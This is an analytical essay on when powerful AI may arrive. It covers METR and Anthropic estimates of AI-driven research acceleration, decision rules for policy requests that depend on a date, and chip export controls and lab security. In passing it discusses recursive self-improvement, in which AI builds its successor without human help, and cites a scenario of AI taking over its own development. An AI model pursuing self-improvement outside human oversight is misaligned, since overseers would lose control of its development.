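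METR's measurements of time horizon allow a rough version of the same calculation with real data. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of four hours, and dependable week-long work would need one of about 260 hours if the risk of failure is constant. The increase requires six doublings, which would take about a year and a half at 89 days each and end in the middle of 2027. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, they would take three and a half years and end in the middle of 2029.

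So in early 2026 a careful person could arrive at 2027, provided that recent progress was the right guide. But the figure is fragile. METR's previous set of tests gave 109 days, and it changed to 89 because METR replaced test tasks and re-measured the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much cleaner than ordinary work. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

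The horizon for reliable work may be shorter than the constant-risk assumption implies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's own capability scores to estimate the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in the spring of 2026. He got about 40 hours at a 50 percent success rate, longer than any task in METR's collection, but only about six hours at 80 percent. Under constant risk, the second figure would be nearly 13 hours. If Todd's estimates are close, dependable week-long work is further off than the 50 percent horizon suggests.

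Amodei describes the record as a "smooth, unyielding increase". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a slightly different conclusion in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

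That supports the forecast in the short run, but the effect may not last. The new training brought large gains while it was still cheap. Raising spending on it from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, and three more would bring it to $1 trillion. Once the new training takes up most of the budget, progress should slow towards its older pace unless something else speeds it up, which the other half of Amodei's argument addresses.

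### The argument from AI that builds AI

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that extrapolating from scaling laws probably underestimates progress, because AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic. This speeds up work on the company's next model, which will in turn speed up work on the one after it. He thought AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation without human help. That would be between January 2027 and January 2028, the same window he gave for powerful AI.

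The weak step in the argument is the one from writing code to making progress. Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of the work needed for a better model by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then runs 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in the autumn of 2026 said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If their work takes up half the time needed to produce a better model, and waiting for chips to finish experiments takes up the other half, a twelvefold gain makes the company only 1.8 times as fast, and no productivity gain could more than double its pace.

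The figure of 12 is probably too high. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey of AI use, explains that people's estimates of how much faster they work tend to overstate how much more value they produce, because they take on extra tasks that are worth doing only because AI does them quickly. The employees' answers also came from interviews and informal polls in the company's Slack chat.

A one-off gain in research speed is also different from progress that keeps accelerating by itself. If each improvement in AI makes research 10 percent faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 20 percent more work because researchers have used up the easy ideas, each step takes longer than the one before and progress slows. If each improvement instead makes research 30 percent faster, with the same 20 percent increase in work, the steps get shorter and progress keeps accelerating. Nobody has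 established which case describes AI research. In a note on the economics of this question, published by METR in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

Anthropic's own evidence includes its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. That share does not translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

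### Twice as fast, according to METR

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version. There it put its central estimate of the speed-up at just under two times and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two times. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. The technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

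The contrary finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

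METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. News reports called this twice the pace of a year earlier, although the comparison covered a longer period. The recent data include several models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and not released, so people outside the company could not have seen the whole acceleration.

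METR was confident that Anthropic had not increased its training computation any faster than before, so computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and thought that other causes had probably played a part in late 2025. If the 80 percent is right, it partly reconciles METR's finding with Anthropic's. A rise in pace from 1 to 1.9 would include about 0.72 from AI, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. But METR thought that the public August report understated the acceleration at the time, and calculated from one indicator in the private version that the pace had already reached 1.97.

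The result is less precise than the headlines suggested. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the data. When it included all developers' models, it got 1.4, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the recent rise is only a correction, or its models' scores may depend less on practice with the tests than its competitors' do. The finding also applies only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

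Other researchers cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. METR responded that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment more than it considers ideal.

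Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its own rules set a safety threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR believed the company had already crossed, and its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. METR has no shares to sell and published caveats that weaken its own result, so its estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's. Anthropic's progress on measurable tasks has probably sped up a good deal, and AI is probably the main reason, but the speedup could easily be a factor of 1.4.

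The difference between a 1.4-fold and a twofold speedup matters for the date. Suppose someone judged in October 2025 that powerful AI was four years away at the old pace, which would mean October 2029. If progress has been twice as fast since then and stays that way, powerful AI arrives in October 2027. At 1.4 times the old pace it arrives in the late summer of 2028, and at 1.1 times in the middle of 2029. This assumes that the speedup applies to messy work as well as clean tests, and that it stays constant.

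It might grow. METR saw no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data within the next twelve months, although it said its view had changed during the assessment and it might have missed something. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at the company told METR of "signs of life" there. On that evidence, AI is helping to develop better AI, but people are still involved in the work.

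### What people outside Anthropic expect

Some outside observers now expect full recursive self-improvement earlier than Amodei expects powerful AI, though the two are different events. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which would mean before the end of 2027. He puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear and that the labs could choose to stop.

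According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This is a company's goal rather than a neutral forecast, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, has investors.

Others were much more cautious, and turned out to be too cautious about 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. In the spring Todd still thought the jump in Anthropic's scores might be a fluke, because one model hardly changes a trend and the company had previously lagged on some measures. That was reasonable given the data then available, but METR's later figures make it harder to hold. Sutton's objection doesn't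 include a date. If he is right that present methods lack something essential, a doubling time fitted to those methods cannot be used to predict when powerful AI will arrive.

These people's forecasts all differ somewhat from Anthropic's. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. This requires great skill in programming and machine learning and the ability to work alone for a long time, but no knowledge of biology or talent for writing. OpenAI's automated researcher needs even less, since people could still choose its projects. Either could exist before powerful AI does, and Amodei's argument implies that full self-improvement would lead to powerful AI soon afterwards. How soon depends partly on the fields in which AI has to wait for experiments.

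## What it means for a policy request to depend on a date

The government has to answer Anthropic's requests before anyone can know whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027, 2029 or 2040. But it can work out in advance how much less useful each requested policy would be if the forecast date were wrong.

### Four relations to a date

A request can relate to an expected date in four ways, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

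| Relation to the date | Everyday example | If the event comes later |
|---|---|---|
| The request is pointless unless the date is right | Booking a babysitter for the night of a concert | Nothing remains of it |
| The date sets the deadline | Painting a nursery before a baby is due | The same job, with more time to do it |
| The date only raises the priority | Mending a leaky roof when storms are due on Saturday | Still worth doing, but other jobs may come first |
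| The request holds whatever the date | Fitting a smoke alarm | All of it remains |

A request is date-dependent if a later arrival would remove its justification or call for a different deadline or size. The babysitter and the nursery are date-dependent, while the roof and the smoke alarm are not. A request can also depend on a date only in part. For example, a request for a certain amount of something by a certain year may have a purpose that holds at any time but a deadline that makes sense only given the forecast.

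We can tell which relation applies by supposing that powerful AI arrives one, three or ten years later than forecast and checking how much of the request would still make sense. A one-year delay hardly counts as an error, since Amodei allows for a year or two in either direction. A three-year delay would put arrival in late 2029 or early 2030, after the end of President Trump's term and so after the latest date in Anthropic's submission. Ten years is long enough for other countries to build whole industries. A request that would be the same despite a ten-year delay does not depend on the forecast.

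Amodei applied this kind of test in a January 2026 footnote, where he wrote that refusing to sell chips to China would be right even if powerful AI were substantially further away. A weakness of the test is that it changes only the date. If powerful AI came ten years late, the most likely reason would be that scaling had stopped working as well, in which case demand for chips and electricity would probably be lower too.

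### Lead time

Lead time is how long a measure takes to have its effect once someone has decided on it. To have its effect by the time powerful AI arrives, a measure has to start at least that far ahead. A testing laboratory might take three years to staff and equip. The government then needed to start by December 2024 if powerful AI arrives in December 2027, but can wait until the end of 2032 if it arrives in December 2035. The government doesn't know which date is right, and if it waits to find out, it may have less than three years left. So even a chance of early arrival can be a good reason to start now.

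The time needed to reach a decision adds to a measure's lead time, and Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to decide. A measure that needs two years of debate and then has a three-year lead time requires five years' notice, whereas Anthropic gave the government about two years' notice in March 2025.

### How likely is likely enough

Weather forecasters have a rule for deciding when an uncertain event justifies a precaution. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, imagine someone who will lose an amount *L* if bad weather strikes but can prevent the loss by spending *C* beforehand. If the chance of bad weather is *p*, the precaution is worthwhile when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, exceeds *C*. When *C* is a tenth of *L*, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent, even though at 11 percent the bad weather usually won't come.

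For a policy request, let *p* be the chance that powerful AI arrives before a later response could be ready. *L* is the loss that acting now avoids, and *C* is the cost of acting too early, which the government has to risk without knowing whether the date is right. For simplicity, the rule counts that cost in full either way. The government should act now if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Here are two requests with invented figures, in billions of dollars:

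| Request | Loss avoided (*L*) | Cost (*C*) | Chance of early arrival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20 | 1 | Above 5 percent |
| Costly | 20 | 10 | Above 50 percent |

An official who sees a 25 percent chance that powerful AI will come early expects either measure to save $5 billion on average, so she should accept the cheap request and turn down the costly one. The cheap request is justified if powerful AI *could* come early, but the costly one is justified only if that is probable.

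Anthropic's wording therefore matters. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that "could" in the company's statements means a chance of perhaps more than 25 percent, and "we expect" means more than 50. On those readings, the weaker wording in the submission is enough to support the less burdensome request, but only the stronger wording in the announcement would support the more burdensome one.

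A measure may also have benefits unrelated to powerful AI. If they outweigh its cost, *C* is negative and the government should adopt the measure even if *p* is zero. Under the rule, this is what it means for a request to hold whatever the date.

A later arrival doesn't always weaken the case for starting now. The invented forecaster gives powerful AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 25 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and 15 percent in 2029. At the start of 2026, a government is choosing whether to begin a two-year measure at once or wait two years. The measure will be ready at the start of 2028 if the government begins at once, and at the start of 2030 if it waits. There is a 35 percent chance that beginning at once helps, because it helps only if powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2029. Before then the measure would be too late either way, and after then it would be ready either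 way.

If every date is a year later, that chance rises to 45 percent, because some of the arrivals that would have come too soon now fall in the period when the measure helps. It drops to 10 percent with a three-year delay and to zero with a ten-year delay. The costly request never passes, and the cheap request fails only with the ten-year delay, when the government can start later.

### What the rule leaves out

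The rule treats the cost of a measure as fixed, but waiting can change it. A restriction usually costs more once businesses have planned around the thing it restricts, whereas equipment often gets cheaper. If the government will eventually need something, getting it too early wastes only the cost of the extra years. For example, opening a laboratory three years early wastes about $300 million plus interest if it costs $100 million a year to run, however much it cost to build.

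Measures can also become less effective as other people adapt. Amodei thinks that denying chips to authoritarian states can slow them by a few years at most, because "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips". A restriction that starts ten years before powerful AI arrives might have little effect left by then. Adaptation is therefore a reason not to start a measure much earlier than its lead time requires.

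The last omission is what happens to a forecaster's reputation when a stated date passes. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) examines this using Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to nine in ten of his alarms may then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

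Roulston and Smith then assume that fewer people heed warnings as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster warns, so if the forecaster warns at 30 percent, 30 percent of people respond. If precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold for a warning is then about 58 percent, whereas the ordinary rule would put it close to zero. This may help explain why Britain's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather only at 60 percent. The same formula raises the threshold for the cheap request above from 5 percent to 58 percent, and for the costly one from 50 percent to 67 percent.

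These figures depend heavily on how impatient the listeners are. With a more tolerant audience and precautions that cost a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold is about 30 percent. The model is also about when to raise an alarm, and an official whose own estimate is 10 percent should still take a cheap precaution. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and let users decide what to do about them.

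Anthropic wrote "we expect" rather than stating a probability. According to the post from Redwood Research, the forecast will probably be clearly false by the middle of 2027. If so, officials may become less willing to listen to Anthropic about anything, including cheap measures that never depended on the date. A stated chance of 25 percent would have been much easier to defend.

### Amodei's preference for narrow measures

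Amodei's advice of January 2026 fits this formula well, though he doesn't use one himself. He tells readers to acknowledge that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, that the dangers he describes may never appear, and that others he hasn't thought of may. He also wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", with simple rules that impose the smallest burden needed. A smaller burden means a lower *C*, so the formula can justify the measure at a lower probability.

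Amodei also rejects an easy way to abuse such reasoning. Setting *L* to the survival of humanity decides the answer in advance, because almost any measure then passes at almost any probability. He objects on the practical ground that people who argue that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake provoke a backlash. Supporters of extreme measures tend to leave this backlash out of *C*.

Anthropic will accept significant burdens itself in response to a credible risk, but Amodei is more reluctant to impose them on people who doubt the risk. An executive who sees a 2 percent chance of powerful AI arriving early will think even the request that demands little is not worthwhile. Amodei thinks such people are mistaken, but he treats their opposition as a reason to keep rules light. He notes that the transparency laws Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt companies with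 annual revenue below $500 million.

### Keeping options open

In June 2026 Amodei gave another reason for Anthropic's early caution, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that society could control a technology early on but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

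Anthropic faced the early half of this dilemma in 2023 and 2024. According to Amodei, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. It had already struggled to write safety rules for itself. He writes that a company following a fixed list of requirements for future models may well spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, and miss some of the biggest dangers. Laws are much harder to revise than a company's own rules. Anthropic therefore asked first for transparency, so that lawmakers could use what developers disclosed to write better rules later.

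*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines four decades of experience and finds the dilemma real but often manageable. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean them up, but they did catch up, partly because air pollution works the same way whatever engine produces it. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to understand in advance, but it helped that a fairly small number of competent operators ran the systems, with several layers of protection against failure.

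Powerful AI lacks the first advantage but has the second to some extent, since few companies can build frontier models. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest cases, which is a fair description of AI. It also warns that catching up later fails if the damage is sudden or irreversible, and Amodei fears that damage from AI could be both.

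Amodei's answer is to prepare. He describes Anthropic's earlier requests, such as transparency laws, chip controls and data on AI's effects on jobs, as measures that "preserve optionality", make a fast reaction possible later, or show what is coming. He says they were not enough but felt like all that was possible at the time. Collingridge also wanted to keep options open. Genus and Stirling explain that he preferred decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost.

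Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Power stations fit this description better than employment surveys do. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build extra supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting growth in demand seems to prove the planners right.

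The value of an option is easy to work out in a simple case. Say there is a 30 percent chance that powerful AI arrives in three years' time, and otherwise it is a long way off. The costly measure above takes three years, costs 10 and avoids a loss of 20. For a further 1, the government can prepare now, so that the measure takes only one year when it is needed. It then has three choices:

- start the full measure now, at a cost of 10;
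- do nothing, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6;
- prepare now and decide in two years, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, if by then the evidence is clear.

Preparing is the best choice, even though the full measure isn't yet worth its cost. But that depends on the evidence arriving in time. If no warning comes before powerful AI does, the government pays for the preparation and still suffers the loss, for an expected total of 7, which is worse than doing nothing. Preparing is better than doing nothing only if the chance of a timely warning is above one in three.

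The government also has to act when the warning comes. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and that he feared the first official responses were already at least a year behind.

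## Export controls on chips and the security of AI laboratories

Export controls delay a country's AI development by denying it the best chips until it can make its own. That delay matters most if powerful AI arrives during it, so the case for the tighter controls Anthropic requested depends on when powerful AI arrives and when China no longer needs American chips. Anthropic's request for better security at AI laboratories is related, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without buying the chips used to train it.

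### Four changes to the chip rules

In the March 2025 submission, Anthropic first asked the government to control the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The export rules did not cover it then. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 at initially training a model but very good at generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of attempted answers, so a chip that generates text quickly also helps with training.

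Two of the other requests built on the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and which was due to take effect that May. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025). Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it aligned its own rules with American ones.

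Anthropic wanted any country with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would have to match American export controls, act against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit for unreviewed orders. A buyer in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and the order didn't count towards the country's cap. A smuggler could have obtained more than 50,000 chips without review by placing thirty orders of 1,699. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (April 2025) mentions smugglers who hid processors in false pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Anthropic named no new limit and left it to the government's End-User Review Committee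 to weigh smuggling against ordinary trade.

The last of the four requests was more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to enforce the rules.

### Why a stolen model would undo the controls

Chip controls make it hard to train a frontier model, but they do nothing to stop someone from copying a finished one. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the whole control regime, and asked for eight security measures:

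- secure channels through which laboratories and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats;
- joint monitoring of rivals' AI with the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest partners;
- a higher priority for foreign AI in the work of those agencies;
- faster security clearances for people in the industry;
- federal security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI;
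- federal standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while chips are working with them;
- purchasing rules that reward secure suppliers;
- a study of the security that highly autonomous models may need.

The requests for export controls and laboratory security support each other. Security makes it harder to get around the controls by stealing a model, and the controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, since a country short of chips could run far fewer copies.

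Most of the security measures make sense whenever powerful AI arrives. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that individual AI systems were already valued in the high billions of dollars, which is reason enough to guard them. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, described how Chinese state-sponsored hackers had already used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The forecast matters more for the most expensive defences, because a laboratory that expects to have powerful AI in 2027 has to be able to resist a foreign intelligence service much sooner than one that expects it in 2037.

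### The two worlds of January 2025

Amodei set out the argument for chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, about five weeks before the submission. The argument has six premises, three of which include a date.

| Premise | Amodei's support for it | Does it carry a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI takes millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars | Companies put every saving in cost into smarter models | No |
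| It will most likely arrive in 2026–2027 | Scaling laws | Yes |
| Several American companies will have the chips | He considers this certain | Yes, by 2026–2027 |
| China can't make enough chips of its own | Huawei's chips are much weaker, and it seems to struggle to meet demand at home | Yes, by 2026–2027 |
| Only well-enforced controls can stop China from getting American chips | $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but $100 billion is hard to hide | No |
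| A temporary lead may become a lasting one | AI can help to build better AI | No |

Amodei concluded that export controls would be the most important factor in whether the world became bipolar or unipolar. In a bipolar world, both the United States and China would have powerful AI. He thought China might then pull ahead, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. In a unipolar world, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time.

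The premise about Chinese production depends most on the date. It was a safe assumption for 2027, but hardly anyone would make it for 2045. The first premise also weakens with time. If the number of chips needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, a system that takes four million chips in 2027 takes one million in 2028 and about 60,000 in 2030, which a smuggler might be able to bring in. A chip ban can therefore keep China some distance behind the leaders, but it can't keep any particular level of AI from China for long, so much of the argument rests on the last premise, that a lead can become lasting. Amodei called that a possibility.

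Amodei rejected the common view that DeepSeek's success showed the controls had failed, saying they were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000, worth about $1 billion. Some were H20s, which were still legal, some were H800s probably shipped before the October 2023 ban, and some were H100s that must have been smuggled. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, also told Congress that DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before the ban.

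That explains DeepSeek well enough, but it makes it hard to test Amodei's claim that controls work. He could credit the controls if Chinese models lag and blame a loophole if they catch up. Clear evidence against his claim would be a Chinese model that matched the American leaders after training only on Chinese chips, without copying from American models.

### Two footnotes and two dates

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that perhaps the most important single action available was to ban sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese government. Two of his footnotes seem to disagree about how much the date of powerful AI matters. In note 35 he opposes selling chips even if powerful AI is much further off, because China is determined to build its own chip industry, will need many years to do it, and would get a big boost from American chips in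 the meantime. In note 46 he expects controls to work for a few years at most before authoritarian states make their own chips.

An invented example shows what follows from the second note. Suppose that powerful AI takes three million leading chips, and that China has everything else it needs. Suppose also that China makes the equivalent of 100,000 of these chips in 2026 and doubles its output every year. Without imports, it would have three million by the end of 2030. If it could also buy a million American chips a year from 2026, it would have three million by the middle of 2028.

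| Powerful AI arrives in the US | China follows, with controls | China follows, without controls | Lead gained from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3 years later | 6 months later | 2½ years |
| End of 2029 | 1 year later | At the same time | 1 year |
| End of 2032 | At the same time | At the same time | None |

In this example, if powerful AI arrives in 2027, well before China can supply itself, controls turn a lead of six months into one of three years. If it arrives in 2030, the benefit is gone. By 2032, American companies have given up seven years of sales and the United States has no lead. These results depend heavily on how fast Chinese production grows. If output rises by half each year instead of doubling, China doesn't reach three million chips until the autumn of 2032, and controls still help if powerful AI arrives in 2031.

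The two footnotes are compatible, because a ban can have limited benefits (note 46) without the United States losing anything important by it (note 35). If the United States loses nothing, even a small chance of a short lead justifies the ban, and it hardly matters when powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI is a long way off, the case for controls therefore depends on whether selling chips would bring any strategic benefit.

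Chips also become outdated, so one sold in 2026 would be of little use in building the best model of 2036. The H200, which was being sold to China in 2026, was already two generations behind Nvidia's leading family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A chip-making machine keeps producing chips, which is why Chhabra calls such equipment "our most durable leverage in the AI race". Controls on machines therefore keep their value better than controls on chips if powerful AI comes late. Anthropic listed these machines among the things worth controlling, but none of its four specific requests of March 2025 was about them.

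### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

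Anthropic chose 2028 because it expected "transformative AI", its term here for the country of geniuses, to have arrived by then. It also argued that decisions made in 2026 would determine who was ahead. This timeline is consistent with arrival in 2027 but allows more time than Amodei's January 2025 essay did.

The company blamed China's closeness on several loopholes:

- **Smuggling.** Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
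- **Remote data centres.** American law covered the sale of a chip but not the renting of time on it. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.
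- **Chip-making equipment.** Chinese factories could still get some foreign tools and have engineers maintain them.

Amodei argued in January 2025 that a million chips are hard to hide and hard to carry across a border. Renting is the biggest problem for this argument, because a Chinese company that rents chips abroad doesn't have to do either. In January 2026 he still wrote that the controls "appear to mostly just work", which is hard to accept given the list Anthropic itself published four months later.

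In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's main model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic said American models led by "at least several months", but called such estimates uncertain. These estimates, both from an interested party, do not clearly show that the controls widened the gap.

The gap in chips was much larger. Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's production of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Such estimates vary a great deal. Chhabra had testified in December 2025 that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American designers' output was probably a hundred times as large. Together, those figures would put Chinese production of computing power at about a quarter of 1 percent of American production.

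Anthropic also cited an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China. As a rough calculation, if the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, a country with an eleventh as much reaches that level about 21 months (log₄ 11 years) later, which is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. By the same calculation, a lag of six months corresponds to only a twofold shortage. If China's shortage of domestically made chips is anywhere near as large as Anthropic says, rented and smuggled chips, distillation and good engineering must have made up for most of it.

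The calculation assumes that both countries learn of new methods at the same time and use the same share of their chips for training. It also suggests a problem for Anthropic's target, because if AI progress runs twice as fast as it used to, the same chip shortage gives a lead of only about ten months. Models would, however, improve as much in those ten months as they once did in 21.

### Whether controls speed up China's own chips

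In February 2025, Goujon and colleagues found it doubtful that American controls would sharply limit Chinese chip production. The controls had cut China off from the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing each layer in several passes. According to press reports based on anonymous sources, SMIC had raised the usable share of the AI chips it makes for Huawei from 20 to 40 percent within a year, which would double its output of usable chips without new machines.

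Two American allies, Japan and the Netherlands, left another gap by restricting new equipment but still letting their companies service machines already in China. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work and China would become independent sooner. Goujon and colleagues concluded that if the United States wanted to gain time, it might be losing some every month that SMIC improved with foreign help. Delay in Washington also gave Huawei ample time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, because the press reported on the planned limits six months before they took effect.

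Anthropic largely agrees about the gap in servicing and wants allies to close it. It denies that controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, because Beijing had begun its main programmes for the industry years earlier. It also thinks Chinese developers can't overcome a chip shortage just by finding more efficient methods, since finding them takes many experiments that also need chips.

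Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises a different objection in ChinAI. When powerful AI arrives may matter much less than when it changes national power. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, he writes, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to have such effects, the benefits of controls shrink and two of their drawbacks grow: China may develop advanced chips sooner, and chip suppliers may rearrange their business to avoid future American controls.

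In the invented example, Ding would make the date in the first column much later, which leaves the United States in the bottom row or beyond it. His objection would therefore hold even if Anthropic were exactly right about 2027.

Anthropic expects armed forces to put new AI abilities into use "in weeks, not years". Ding answers that the company relies on a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Ding's history seems the better guide for whole armies, but Anthropic has the stronger case on computer attacks, because the hackers who misused Claude Code needed no new factories, training or doctrine. So a lead of a year or two could matter a great deal in cyber operations but little in shipbuilding.

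Ding also doubts that China would win if the two countries had equally good models, and notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Anthropic points instead to industrial capacity. Chhabra says China's manufacturing and defence base is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. These comparisons support different conclusions, because a country whose businesses are slow to adopt cloud computing can still build weapons quickly.

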